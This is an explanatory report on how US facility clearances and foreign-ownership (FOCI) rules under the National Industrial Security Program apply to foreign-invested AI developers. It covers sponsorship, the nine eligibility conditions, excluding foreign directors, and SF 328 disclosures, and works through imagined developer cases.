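# Facility Clearances and Foreign-Ownership Mitigation for Foreign-Invested AI Companies

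## What a facility clearance is and why an AI developer might need one

A facility clearance is a decision by the United States government that a company may have access to classified information. Despite the name, the decision concerns the company as an organisation, not its buildings, and federal rules use the more accurate term "entity eligibility determination". The government makes these decisions under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which governs how private companies receive and protect classified information. A company without a favourable decision cannot receive classified information under the programme, even if all its employees hold personal clearances.

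Officials examine each company for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), meaning a foreign interest's power over the company that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018), a directive that binds federal agencies, makes a company under FOCI ineligible for access to classified information until it has measures in place that mitigate or negate the FOCI. A company that already holds a clearance when foreign influence arises may keep it while it negotiates in good faith, as long as nothing suggests that classified information is at risk. The rule matters in practice to several leading AI developers, which have taken money from foreign corporations and from sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds).

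### Why an AI developer would want access

Most of an AI developer's work requires no classified information, but one reason to want some is to guard against espionage. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, has the model. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, described the weights in 2024 as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Developers appear to take the threat seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for roles monitoring its own staff. Anthropic also told investors in its stock-market filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more to do so.

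Developers can receive some government warnings without a clearance. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on "distillation", in which a developer queries a stronger model on a large scale to extract its abilities. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies and put the total extracted since 2024 at billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In an April memo, the White House had already promised to share more information with companies about such campaigns (Defense One, 2026).

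A public advisory can name companies and describe tactics, but it can seldom explain how the agencies know, because information derived from intelligence sources and methods is itself a protected category. Outsiders cannot judge how much useful detail the agencies withhold. At least one AI developer, Anthropic, thought the gap worth closing. In March 2025 it recommended that the White House set up classified communication channels between AI developers and intelligence agencies and speed up clearances for people in the industry.

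Developers also want to sell to the parts of government that work on classified networks. In May 2026 the Defense Department, now called the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on such networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The work goes back to July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of records on those contracts and reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the prototypes built under them became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

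Anthropic was early to this market and has since lost much of it. The Washington Times (2025) reported in June 2025 that agencies were already using Anthropic's custom government models in classified settings. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over Anthropic's insistence on contract terms restricting mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a senior Pentagon official who said that about 90% of the military's classified work on Anthropic models had moved to other vendors by September 2026. The dispute did not involve foreign investors.

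A developer whose model runs on a classified network does not necessarily need a facility clearance. Some military users, for example, reached Anthropic's models through Maven, a system supplied by the contractor Palantir. The requirement depends on whether the developer has access to classified information. The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the programme's rulebook for companies, defines access as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of such information (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations). If a cleared contractor runs the software and the developer's own staff never see the data, the developer plausibly has no access and needs no clearance. It does need one once its engineers have to read outputs or trace a fault on the live system. The manual also covers work that requires no classified knowledge, if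 ordinary physical measures cannot keep the workers from seeing or overhearing classified information. A technician servicing a server room could fall under that provision.

Government testing is another reason a developer might need a clearance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, evaluates new models, and developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

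A month later, the White House issued *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order directing agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, points out that developers may therefore learn little about how the government evaluated their models, and have limited means of contesting the result. A clearance would not entitle a developer to see the assessment, but a developer without one could not ordinarily see the classified part.

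### Classification levels and proscribed information

The government sorts classified information into three levels by the harm to national security that officials would reasonably expect from its disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. A clearance at one level also covers the levels below it.

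The rules also list five categories of information, cutting across the three levels, that they call proscribed information. Cleared companies routinely handle this material despite the name, but extra limits apply when the company is under foreign ownership.

| Category | What it covers | Agency that controls release |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | All information at the highest of the three levels | No single agency |
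| Communications security (COMSEC) | Measures and material that protect government telecommunications, except certain cryptographic equipment that holds no key or only an unclassified one | National Security Agency |
| Restricted Data (RD) | Design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons; production of special nuclear material; its use in producing energy | Department of Energy |
| Special access programme (SAP) information | Especially sensitive information under tighter controls than its level would normally require | No single agency |
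| Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) | Intelligence concerning or derived from sources, methods or analytical processes | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |

Information classified below Top Secret can also be proscribed. A Secret document about warhead design is proscribed because it contains Restricted Data, though one about supply convoys ordinarily is not. Much of the classified work AI developers might want probably involves proscribed information. Detailed intelligence about a foreign service's attempts to steal model weights would often be SCI, and a serious test of whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon could well involve Restricted Data. A company with a Secret clearance and no access to proscribed information could still do useful work on Secret networks, but it might not get the briefings it most wanted.

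### Four approvals that people often confuse

Having a clearance and having a SCIF require separate approvals, and a company can have one without the other, although news reports tend to treat them as roughly the same thing.

A facility clearance makes a company eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. The government may limit the clearance to a particular contract or sponsoring agency. A company cannot apply on its own, because a government agency or an already cleared company must sponsor it.

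A personnel clearance is the equivalent decision about an individual. A cleared individual may see a particular piece of classified information only after signing a nondisclosure agreement, and only if someone authorised to hold the information decides that he or she needs it for the work. Employing or consulting cleared people does not give a company a facility clearance. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Whatever clearances such people hold, they cannot pass classified information to an uncleared company. However, a company's most senior managers generally need personnel clearances before the company can get a facility clearance.

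Neither of these decisions allows a company to keep classified material on its premises. That requires safeguarding approval, which under the Information Security Oversight Office directive is a separate finding that the company can protect what it stores. The agency commissioning the work specifies in the contract whether storage is necessary. If it isn't, employees do their classified work at government sites or other contractors' facilities. This arrangement is normal, and a developer that wanted only occasional threat briefings might never need more. Processing classified information on a computer at the company's own site requires a further authorisation for the system itself.

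The approval that attracts most attention is government accreditation of a room or building for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which makes it a SCI facility, or SCIF. The Director of National Intelligence has authority over access to SCI. A company may be approved to store Secret documents in a suitable safe without having a SCIF. Private security measures, however elaborate, are no substitute for accreditation. The Financial Times report that Constantin summarises describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" inside OpenAI's offices. These may protect trade secrets very well, but they are not evidence of an accredited room.

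### The programme's legal basis

President George H. W. Bush created the NISP on 6 January 1993 with Executive Order 12829, as a single, integrated programme for protecting classified information in industry. The order made the Secretary of Defense the programme's executive agent, responsible for issuing its operating manual, and gave policy oversight to the Information Security Oversight Office, a part of the National Archives. Under the programme's stated policy, contractors must protect classified information as well as the executive branch does, and agencies should avoid redundant requirements that hold back American industry.

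Two regulations now implement the order. The first, 32 CFR Part 2004, governs how agencies run the programme, including how they decide whether a company is eligible and what they do about foreign influence. The oversight office first issued it in 2006 and revised it substantially in 2018. The second, 32 CFR Part 117, is the operating manual, usually known as the NISPOM, which sets out what companies must do. For many years the manual was not a regulation and bound companies chiefly through clauses in their contracts. The Defense Department published it as a federal rule in December 2020. The rule took effect on 24 February 2021, and companies had six months to comply with most of it.

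### The agencies that grant and oversee clearances

Five bodies have authority to clear companies and oversee them. The rules call them cognizant security agencies (CSAs).

The Defense Department has by far the broadest responsibility, covering its own contractors, those of every agency that is not a CSA or part of one, and most contractors of the Department of Homeland Security. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is not a CSA, so if CAISI released classified information to a developer during testing, the Defense Department would ordinarily be responsible for that developer's clearance.

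The Department of Energy has authority over information classified under the Atomic Energy Act, including Restricted Data. This now matters to AI developers because, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes, private AI development has become closely entangled with the national laboratories and with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department in charge of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers classified information in its programmes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence covers intelligence sources and methods, including SCI, and acts as the responsible agency for the CIA. The Department of Homeland Security has authority over one narrow programme, through which it shares classified cybersecurity information with operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and power plants.

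The government tries to give each company a single responsible CSA, but it does not always succeed because some agencies have statutory powers they cannot hand over. A developer that ran models on military networks and worked with nuclear weapons data might well answer to two CSAs.

The Defense Department delegates the daily work to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears companies and then inspects them. DCSA is responsible for an estimated 90 to 95 percent of classified contracts across the federal government, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Most AI developers seeking a clearance would therefore deal with DCSA.

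DCSA is a small office for the job, with just over 470 people working on industrial security and about $160 million in spending in fiscal year 2025. That year it carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and recorded 815 violations by contractors and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities at cleared facilities. GAO found that DCSA conducts less than 40% of its required inspections. This shortfall matters particularly for foreign investment, because an agreement that limits a foreign owner's power protects little if nobody checks that the company complies. The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendations. In August 2026 it produced a plan, to be completed by the end of September 2027, that includes moving staff into industrial security and changing how often companies are reviewed.

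## How a company gets a facility clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance, so a sponsor must request one. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, section 117.9 of the NISPOM, requires the request to come from either a government contracting activity (the agency office that needs the classified work done) or a contractor that already holds a clearance. Once DCSA accepts the request, it examines the company's ownership, management and conduct, while the company's most senior officers apply for personnel clearances. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described much the same sequence in September 2026, so recent efforts to speed up the process have not removed the need for a sponsor.

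### Sponsorship

A sponsor has to show that the company needs access to classified information for a particular piece of government work. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), the manual that governs DCSA's procedures, lists documents that can support a request. They include a contract, a request for proposals or information, and a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and a company do research together. An agency can sponsor a company during the bidding stage if bidders have to see classified material. It can also award the contract first, but the company then can't start the classified portions of the work until it is cleared, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security classification requirements and guidance*, part of the directive that binds agencies.

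For some AI developers, a cleared contractor may be the more realistic sponsor. For example, if a defence contractor runs a developer's model on a classified network and wants the developer's engineers to fix faults there, it can sponsor the developer as a subcontractor. A contractor must ask for the clearance process to begin if a prospective subcontractor needs a clearance and lacks one, according to Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide from the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net. A developer that holds the main contract and passes all the classified work to a cleared subcontractor still needs a clearance at least as high as the subcontractor's.

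The clearance system is poorly suited to threat briefings because access to classified information must serve a legitimate government requirement. A developer has good reason to want to know which foreign intelligence service is after its model weights, but protecting its own property does not obviously qualify. Without a contract or agreement, a sponsor also has little to put in the request. Jones lists the lack of an obvious, genuine need for classified access among the five most common reasons DCSA rejects sponsorship requests.

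There are ways round the problem. An agency might decide it needs the developer's help against foreign theft and write classified exchanges into a research agreement. CAISI's testing agreements, some of which cover classified environments, could plausibly support a clearance request if the developer's staff had to see classified results. A developer could also win a small classified contract for something unrelated. An ordinary clearance is not tied to one contract, so an agency with relevant intelligence could then brief the company's cleared staff, up to the level of the clearance, if it judged that they needed to know. Other arrangements, such as the Department of Homeland Security's programme for critical infrastructure, do not require a classified contract.

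In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, announced a plan to speed up the process for young companies (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances for startups*).

### The nine eligibility conditions

A sponsored company must meet nine conditions, and must go on meeting them for as long as it holds the clearance:

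1. It needs access to classified information for a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign government, and that access is consistent with US national security interests.
2. It is organised under the laws of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia, an organised US territory or a federally acknowledged tribe.
3. It is located in the United States or its territories.
4. It has a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings.
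5. Its senior management official, facility security officer and insider threat programme senior official hold eligibility for access to classified information, and no exclusion bars them from government contracts.
6. It is not under FOCI to such a degree that a clearance would be inconsistent with the national interest.
7. It has enough authorised and cleared employees to carry out the programme's requirements.
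8. It does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security.
9. It meets any further requirements that the responsible agency, the law or government-wide policy imposes.

The second condition depends on where a company is incorporated, not on who owns it. A Delaware corporation with foreign shareholders meets it, and so does a foreign company's Delaware subsidiary, but a foreign company's American branch office does not. The sixth condition covers ownership, and every applicant discloses its foreign ties on a form called the SF 328.

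The sixth and eighth conditions depend on the judgment of the responsible agency, which for most AI developers would be the Defense Department acting through DCSA. The eighth is so broad that a developer might agree to every measure DCSA proposed for its foreign investors and still fail to get a clearance because officials saw some other risk in the company. The rule doesn't give a company a right to a clearance for meeting the more objective conditions.

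### The three officers who must hold clearances

The fifth condition names three positions, whose duties appear in the eCFR's *Procedures*, section 117.7 of the NISPOM.

The senior management official is accountable for the company's management and operations, including its protection of classified information, and cannot delegate that accountability. The official must stay fully informed about the company's classified work and make decisions using classified threat reports. Under the Department of Defense manual, the official normally reports directly to the board. At a developer seeking a clearance for the whole company, the senior management official would therefore usually be the chief executive. A vice-president for government sales would probably not have enough authority.

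The facility security officer supervises the daily security measures. The insider threat programme senior official runs the company's programme for spotting employees who might leak or steal classified information. One employee may hold more than one of the three positions, so a small company might appoint the same person as facility security officer and insider threat official. All three officials must hold personnel clearances at the level of the company's own clearance. They must also be US citizens, except in unusual cases where the government grants eligibility for one limited purpose. A developer that processes classified information on its own computers also needs a cleared information system security manager.

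The Department of Defense manual also requires a clearance for the chair of a corporation's board. If the by-laws rotate the chair among the directors, every director who could take a turn has to apply, though DCSA can issue the facility clearance as soon as the current chair is cleared. These details may change, as the department was about to circulate both volumes of the manual for a month of review in March 2026, according to minutes of the programme's advisory committee, NISPPAC (2026).

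### Excluding everyone else by resolution

The company also has to list its other key management personnel. These include anyone who holds a majority interest in the company, and anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence or decide matters affecting its management or classified contracts. The definition can include people without executive titles, and Jones argues that it covers a silent investor with a veto on the board.

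For each person on the list, the government either requires a clearance or allows the company to exclude that person formally. To exclude someone, the governing board passes a resolution using wording that NISPOM prescribes and sends the government a copy. The board must affirm that the person does not need and will not have access to the classified information the company receives, and can be effectively and formally excluded from it. The board must also affirm that the person's position would not let him or her adversely affect the company's policies or practices in carrying out classified contracts. A narrower resolution allows someone access at one level, such as Secret, and excludes that person from a higher one.

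Exclusion is routine for directors who have no involvement in government work, and it spares them a background investigation. However, the government decides who may be excluded. The part about influence is harder to satisfy than the part about access, because a company can easily keep documents away from an executive but may find it much harder to affirm truthfully that a powerful executive cannot affect how the company performs a contract.

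### A developer with one foreign director and one foreign executive

In an imaginary case, an agency has sponsored a developer for a Secret clearance. The developer is incorporated in Delaware, is based in San Francisco and has seven directors. Its chief executive and chair are American, as are the employees it has picked for the two security positions. One director is a French citizen, and the chief technology officer is a Canadian living in California as a permanent resident. Neither represents a foreign investor.

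Their nationality does not rule out a facility clearance, because the Department of Defense manual expressly allows a company to have foreign officers and directors if it is otherwise eligible and its overall level of foreign influence is acceptable. But only US citizens can receive personnel clearances, so the company must exclude both of them.

This should be simple for the French director. The board passes the resolution, and the director stays out of any discussion that would disclose classified information. The director could not chair the board, because the chair needs a clearance. If the by-laws rotated the chair among all seven directors, the company would presumably have to amend them.

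The chief technology officer is the harder case. If she decides which version of the model goes onto the classified network, sets its safeguards and assigns the engineers who maintain it, the board could hardly affirm that her position gives her no way to affect the company's performance of classified contracts. The board might transfer those decisions to a cleared American who reports to the chief executive, and record the change in the company's governance documents. Whether DCSA would accept this probably depends on how separate she was in practice from the classified work, since she would still control the research that produced the model. The board could make the same affirmation with little difficulty about an executive who ran European marketing.

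The case would be more serious if the chief executive were the Canadian, because the company would then have no eligible senior management official and would need a new chief executive or a different corporate structure. It would also be more serious if a foreign investor had appointed the French director under a contractual right, because excluding the director would still leave the investor able to appoint another. DCSA would treat the right itself as a source of FOCI and would expect an agreement that limited it.

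### Parent companies and subsidiaries

Many companies reduce these problems by placing their government work in a subsidiary. DCSA considers the parent and the subsidiary separately. If it decides the parent needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. But if the subsidiary will do all the classified work, the Code of Federal Regulations allows the government to exclude the parent instead.

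The Department of Defense manual calls for excluding the parent company unless it has its own requirement for classified information. The parent's board resolves to exclude the parent from all classified information and gives the subsidiary full authority to safeguard it independently. Companies further up the ownership chain generally do the same. A parent that needs only Secret information while its subsidiary handles Top Secret can obtain a Secret clearance and exclude itself from Top Secret information.

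The subsidiary has to be a separate legal entity. If a developer just calls one of its teams a public-sector division, that team is still part of the company, and the head office needs a clearance at the highest level held anywhere in the organisation.

Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide for startups, says some companies set up subsidiaries solely for US government business and design them around the requirements of classified work. AUECO's *How to become a cleared facility* (2022), a presentation for university compliance officers, similarly suggests considering a separate legal entity that is financially and legally independent enough of the university to hold the clearance.

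This arrangement has clear advantages for an AI developer. The subsidiary can have a small board of Americans and its own American chief executive, who serves as senior management official. The imaginary developer's Canadian chief technology officer could keep her job at the parent but would have no authority over the subsidiary's classified contracts. Most of the company's researchers, including foreign citizens, could continue their work as before.

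Foreign investment in a parent company still counts when the government assesses a subsidiary for FOCI. Foreign interests can exercise power indirectly, so the government considers every parent up to the ultimate owner. Even an excluded parent has to complete an SF 328.

A parent and subsidiary can share classified information only if both hold clearances at the necessary level. This gives the arrangement a practical drawback that may be greater for AI developers than for most contractors. If the parent trains the models and employs the people who understand them best, the subsidiary cannot show those people a faulty classified output. It has to describe the fault in unclassified terms or employ enough cleared engineers to fix it alone. The parent would also normally hold the model weights and employ the staff who guard them, but the subsidiary could not pass classified threat warnings on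 to those staff. A developer that wanted its security team to receive such warnings would have to employ some of the team in the subsidiary, and they still could not tell uncleared colleagues what they had learned.

### From sponsorship to decision

After accepting a sponsorship request, DCSA sends the company a welcome email, and the company's deadlines are counted from that email. Jones reports that the company has until day 20 to submit its governance documents and forms, and until day 45 to submit its key managers' investigation requests and fingerprints. Weekends and holidays count. A DCSA representative reviews the package and meets with the company, and the two sides negotiate any FOCI mitigation. The company also signs a security agreement with the government. It pays no fee but bears the cost of complying with the programme's rules.

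DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them because something is missing or incomplete, according to agency figures from December 2025 that Jones cites. The usual problems are faulty corporate ownership charts, faulty answers on the SF 328, and lists of key managers that contradict the company's governance documents. A developer with several share classes, special voting rights and many foreign investors would have plenty of chances to make such mistakes.

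DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) introduced rules to reduce repeated submissions. A company gets one chance to correct the faults DCSA identifies before it risks removal from the queue, according to a law firm's summary, *DCSA Implements Updated Facility Clearance Procedures* (2023). If the corrected material raises new questions, the package goes through a new first review. ClearanceJobs reports that the developers of TurboFCL, a tool for preparing packages, have opened its test version to any organisation pursuing a clearance. DCSA also had a new handbook in draft in March 2026.

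DCSA publishes no current processing time for facility clearances, citing "many variables" on its website. Its last public estimate dates from June 2020, when *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance* (Mudd, Johns and Wagner, 2020) gave an average of 180 days, and about a year for mitigation at companies under FOCI.

A company's key managers need personnel clearances before it can receive a final facility clearance. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives DCSA's times for industry in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026 as 227 days for Top Secret and 156 days for Secret. These figures cover only the fastest 90% of cases and include all contractor employees, so they are a rough guide to how long a chief executive would wait. Still, a final Top Secret facility clearance will probably take most of a year for a developer whose leaders have never held clearances,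 even if the developer has no foreign investors.

The number of companies waiting has fallen. Jones cites DCSA budget documents that show 247 pending cases for fiscal year 2025, down from 307 and 482 in earlier counts, and 1,132 clearances issued that year. She rightly warns against inferring a waiting time from the size of the queue.

While the investigations continue, DCSA can issue an interim clearance at its sole discretion. The key managers must first qualify for interim personnel clearances, and DCSA must have resolved any FOCI. An interim clearance therefore shortens a developer's wait for background checks but not for negotiations over a foreign investor.

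Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has obtained a facility clearance. The rule bars a company from using its clearance for advertising or promotion, though it may advertise jobs that require personnel clearances. Such a job ad suggests that a developer does or expects to do classified work, but it is weak evidence that the developer itself holds a facility clearance.

### Interim, invalidated, revoked and terminated clearances

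A final facility clearance remains in force until the government terminates or revokes it. The government can also invalidate it temporarily.

| Status | Usual reason | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Interim | Investigations of key managers are unfinished | It may start classified work. Interim Secret gives no access to communications security information, Restricted Data or NATO information; interim Top Secret gives access to these only up to Secret |
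| Invalidated | A change at the company, or a breach of the rules, puts the protection of classified information in doubt | It cannot bid for or win new classified contracts. Existing work continues only if the contracting agency agrees |
| Revoked | The company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information or follow the rules | It loses access and must return classified material or dispose of it as instructed |
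| Terminated | The company no longer needs access | Same practical effect as revocation, with no finding of fault |

A clearance ordinarily ends through termination, which a company can request. The Department of Defense manual calls for termination when a company has gone 12 months without classified contract work or authorised access and has no immediate prospect of a classified contract. DCSA gives 30 days' notice. A company whose clearance is revoked can seek a new one, but it needs to correct the problem and find an agency willing to submit a new request.

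Invalidation matters most to a developer that is still raising money, because a new foreign investor counts as a changed condition. Under the manual, DCSA will not immediately invalidate a clearance because of new foreign influence if the company told it beforehand and submitted an acceptable plan for dealing with that influence. A developer that closed a funding round before reporting it would lose that protection. A new chief executive can also count as a changed condition. The board can temporarily exclude the new chief executive while the investigation proceeds, as long as another cleared employee can carry out the security duties of the post. It cannot temporarily exclude the facility security officer or the insider threat official.

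If DCSA invalidates a clearance, it notifies the agencies that have classified contracts with the company, and each has 15 days to decide whether the work may continue. An agency that depends heavily on a developer's model might well let the work continue, but the developer still could not compete for new classified contracts until it had fixed the problem.

The government seldom invalidates or revokes a clearance. Jones found 24 invalidations and no revocations recorded for fiscal year 2025. Companies may be fixing their problems before DCSA has to act, but she reports that DCSA assesses only about 49% of the facilities that require an annual assessment, so the numbers may be low partly because it misses problems.

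## How the government decides whether a company is under foreign influence

A foreign-funded AI developer seeking a facility clearance is likely to have the most trouble with the condition on foreign influence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, part of the directive that binds agencies, defines a US company as under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could result in unauthorised access to classified information or harm the company's performance of a classified contract.

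The foreign interest can hold this power directly or indirectly, through shares, a contract or similar means. Influence over the appointment of a single board member can be enough. A power that the foreign interest has never used can also be enough if it could use it later, so DCSA does not have to show that an investor has interfered with the company or intends to.

The power must also have some bearing on classified work. A shareholder's legal right to inspect the annual accounts is unlikely to expose classified information. The power to remove the chief executive is more serious, because the chief executive usually appoints the facility security officer and is accountable for protecting classified information.

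The eCFR edition of the NISPOM defines a foreign interest as any foreign government or its representative, any business organised under foreign law, or any person who is not a US citizen or national. A US permanent resident therefore counts as a foreign interest. The NISPOM also repeats the directive's definition of FOCI, except that the party exercising power is a "foreign government" rather than a "foreign interest". Read literally, this would mean that a private foreign corporation could never put a company under FOCI. The difference is almost certainly a drafting error, since the same section treats government ownership as only one of eight factors to consider.

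### Why no ownership percentage settles the question

The definition of FOCI contains no ownership percentage, unlike the arms-export regulations, which define foreign ownership as foreign persons owning more than 50% of a firm's voting securities, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership and foreign control*. A percentage limit can misjudge influence. For example, a 10% limit would catch an investor who holds 20% of a developer in non-voting shares and has no say in how it is run, but miss one who holds 2% and has a contractual veto over the choice of chief executive.

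A developer negotiating a funding round cannot look up a foreign ownership percentage that is certain to be acceptable. A smaller stake is generally safer, but the rights attached to it may matter more than its size.

A finding of FOCI does not necessarily prevent a clearance, because foreign influence makes a company ineligible only when it is excessive. Jones points out in the July 2026 guide *FOCI and the SF-328* that many cleared companies have foreign shareholders.

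### The SF 328 and an imaginary developer

DCSA starts with the SF 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, on which a company answers nine yes-or-no questions and supplies documents for every "yes". The form changed substantially on 12 May 2025. Squire Patton Boggs' *New, More Comprehensive Standard Form (SF) 328 (Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests)*, a law firm's note, calls these the first major changes in recent memory. GSA's official page for the form, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), dates the current revision to February 2026. The questions and thresholds that Jones quotes from that revision match those in the May 2025 revision, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025).

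Suppose that an agency has sponsored an American AI developer with the following foreign ties:

| Foreign party | Stake or business | Right to appoint directors |
|---|---|---|
| First fund of a Gulf state | 4% of the shares | None |
| Second fund of the same state | 3% of the shares | None |
| Japanese corporation | 12% of the shares | One of nine |
| Customers outside the United States | 18% of last year's revenue | None |

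American investors own the other 81%. The Japanese corporation has appointed one of its own executives, a Japanese citizen, to the board. The developer would have to answer "yes" to six of the nine questions.

| Subject of the question | Answer | What a reviewer would want next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A foreign person owns 5% or more of any class of shares | Yes | Shareholder agreements, a list of owners showing votes as well as equity, and a chart of every entity above the company |
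| 2. The company owns 10% or more of a foreign business | No, unless it has a subsidiary or similar stake abroad | What that business does for the company, and which of the company's staff manage it |
| 3. A foreign person sits on the board or holds a management position | Yes | The director's duties, citizenship, immigration status and earlier ties to the company's owners and managers |
| 4. A foreign person has power over board or management appointments, or over company decisions | Yes | By-laws and agreements, and a list of decisions the foreign person can make alone |
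| 5. The company has contracts or other arrangements with foreign persons | Yes | Names and countries, the technology or services involved, and any link to government work |
| 6. The company has debts or other obligations to foreign persons | No, unless it has a foreign lender or similar creditor | Collateral, loan conditions and what happens on default |
| 7. The company gets 5% of its revenue or net income from one foreign person, or 15% from all foreign persons together | Yes, because of the 15% threshold | A breakdown by source, and whether controlled technology was involved |
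| 8. A manager or director works for, advises or represents a foreign person | Yes | A signed statement about the outside position |
| 9. Anything else suggests that a foreign person could influence the company in a harmful way | No, if the other answers are complete | Names, dates, methods and outcomes |

Neither Gulf fund reaches 5% by itself, but both belong to the same state, which indirectly owns 7%, and the ownership question covers indirect holdings. The May 2025 instructions also require a company to add together the stakes of holders from the same country and to identify each holder if the total is 5% or more. On Jones's reading, the combined figure can trigger a "yes" even if no single holder reaches the threshold. The imaginary developer has to answer "yes" anyway because of the Japanese corporation, but its explanation must also include the Gulf funds.

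The 5% threshold applies to each class of shares separately, which matters for a company that has issued a new class in each funding round. A fund with 3% of the whole company might own 20% of one class of preferred shares, and that alone would require a "yes".

Investing through an American company would not necessarily let the Gulf funds avoid disclosure. The form uses the definition of a foreign person in the rules of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, which includes any entity that a foreign person controls or could control. Under *Control* in the Code of Federal Regulations, either a majority or a "dominant minority" of the votes can give an investor control. A Delaware investment vehicle that the Gulf state controlled would therefore still be a foreign person.

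The Japanese corporation's board seat accounts for three of the six "yes" answers. The answer on appointments is "yes" because the corporation has the power to choose a director, even though one director out of nine can't outvote the others. The answer would be the same if the corporation had left the seat empty for years or appointed an American. If it appointed an American, the developer could answer "no" on foreign board members, but it would still have to disclose the right to appoint and, if the American worked for or represented the corporation, that relationship.

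A reviewer would want to know what powers the director has besides voting. For example, the shareholder agreement might require the director's consent before the company takes on a large contract, or give the director a seat on the committee that approves security spending. The director would also have to complete a statement covering the duties of the outside job, the share of working time it takes, how often the director visits the corporation each year, and whether the director has ever registered as an agent of a foreign government.

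Almost any AI developer with international business would have to answer "yes" to the question about contracts. The question covers informal understandings and side letters, private agreements that often give one investor rights the others lack. A side letter promising the Gulf funds early access to new models, for example, would require disclosure even though the funds have no board seat. The instructions also mention visa sponsorships and technology-sharing agreements.

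The company must make reasonable efforts to know whom it deals with, but it doesn't have to ask every customer about its nationality. It may summarise its foreign dealings by country if they are numerous, unrelated to defence or nuclear work, and represent under 5% of gross income. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% limit applies to each dealing or to all of them together. If it applies to the total, the imaginary developer's 18% would rule out a summary. Even when a summary is allowed, the company must fully identify foreign suppliers whose products or services it uses in government contracts, and foreign firms that provide services such as recruiting, accounting or IT.

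The government estimates that the form takes 100 minutes to complete, an average that includes companies with nothing to disclose. Jones sensibly treats this as a minimum. A developer with several classes of shares would probably need its lawyers to check every investor agreement, and knowingly giving a false answer is a crime.

### How DCSA weighs the answers

A "yes" answer leads DCSA to make what the NISPOM calls a risk-based determination. DCSA decides whether the company is under FOCI, how much this threatens national security or the performance of classified contracts, and what measures, if any, would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

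Volume 2 of the Department of Defense manual, which covers FOCI, tells reviewers to consider relevant information beyond the company's answers, such as stock-market filings, by-laws, loan agreements and shareholder agreements. If a corporate family is complicated, they may ask several of its companies for separate forms. DCSA's counterintelligence office also contributes "all-source intelligence" to clearance decisions, according to a DCSA fact sheet (2024). Reviewers may therefore know things about an investor that the developer does not, and might be unable to share them with a company that has no clearance.

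The rules list eight factors, which officials must consider together:

1. Any record of economic or government espionage against US targets.
2. Any record of enforcement action against the company for transferring technology without authorisation.
3. The company's record of complying with US laws, regulations and contracts.
4. The type and sensitivity of the information the company would see.
5. The source, nature and extent of the foreign influence, including whether foreign interests hold a majority or a minority, traced up to the ultimate parent.
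6. Any relevant security and information-exchange agreements between governments.
7. Full or partial ownership or control by a foreign government.
8. Anything else that shows a foreign interest could control or influence the company.

Under the NISPOM, the assessment can cover the company, its foreign investors, and their governments. If an investor's home country spies on American firms, that may therefore count against the investor even if its own record is clean.

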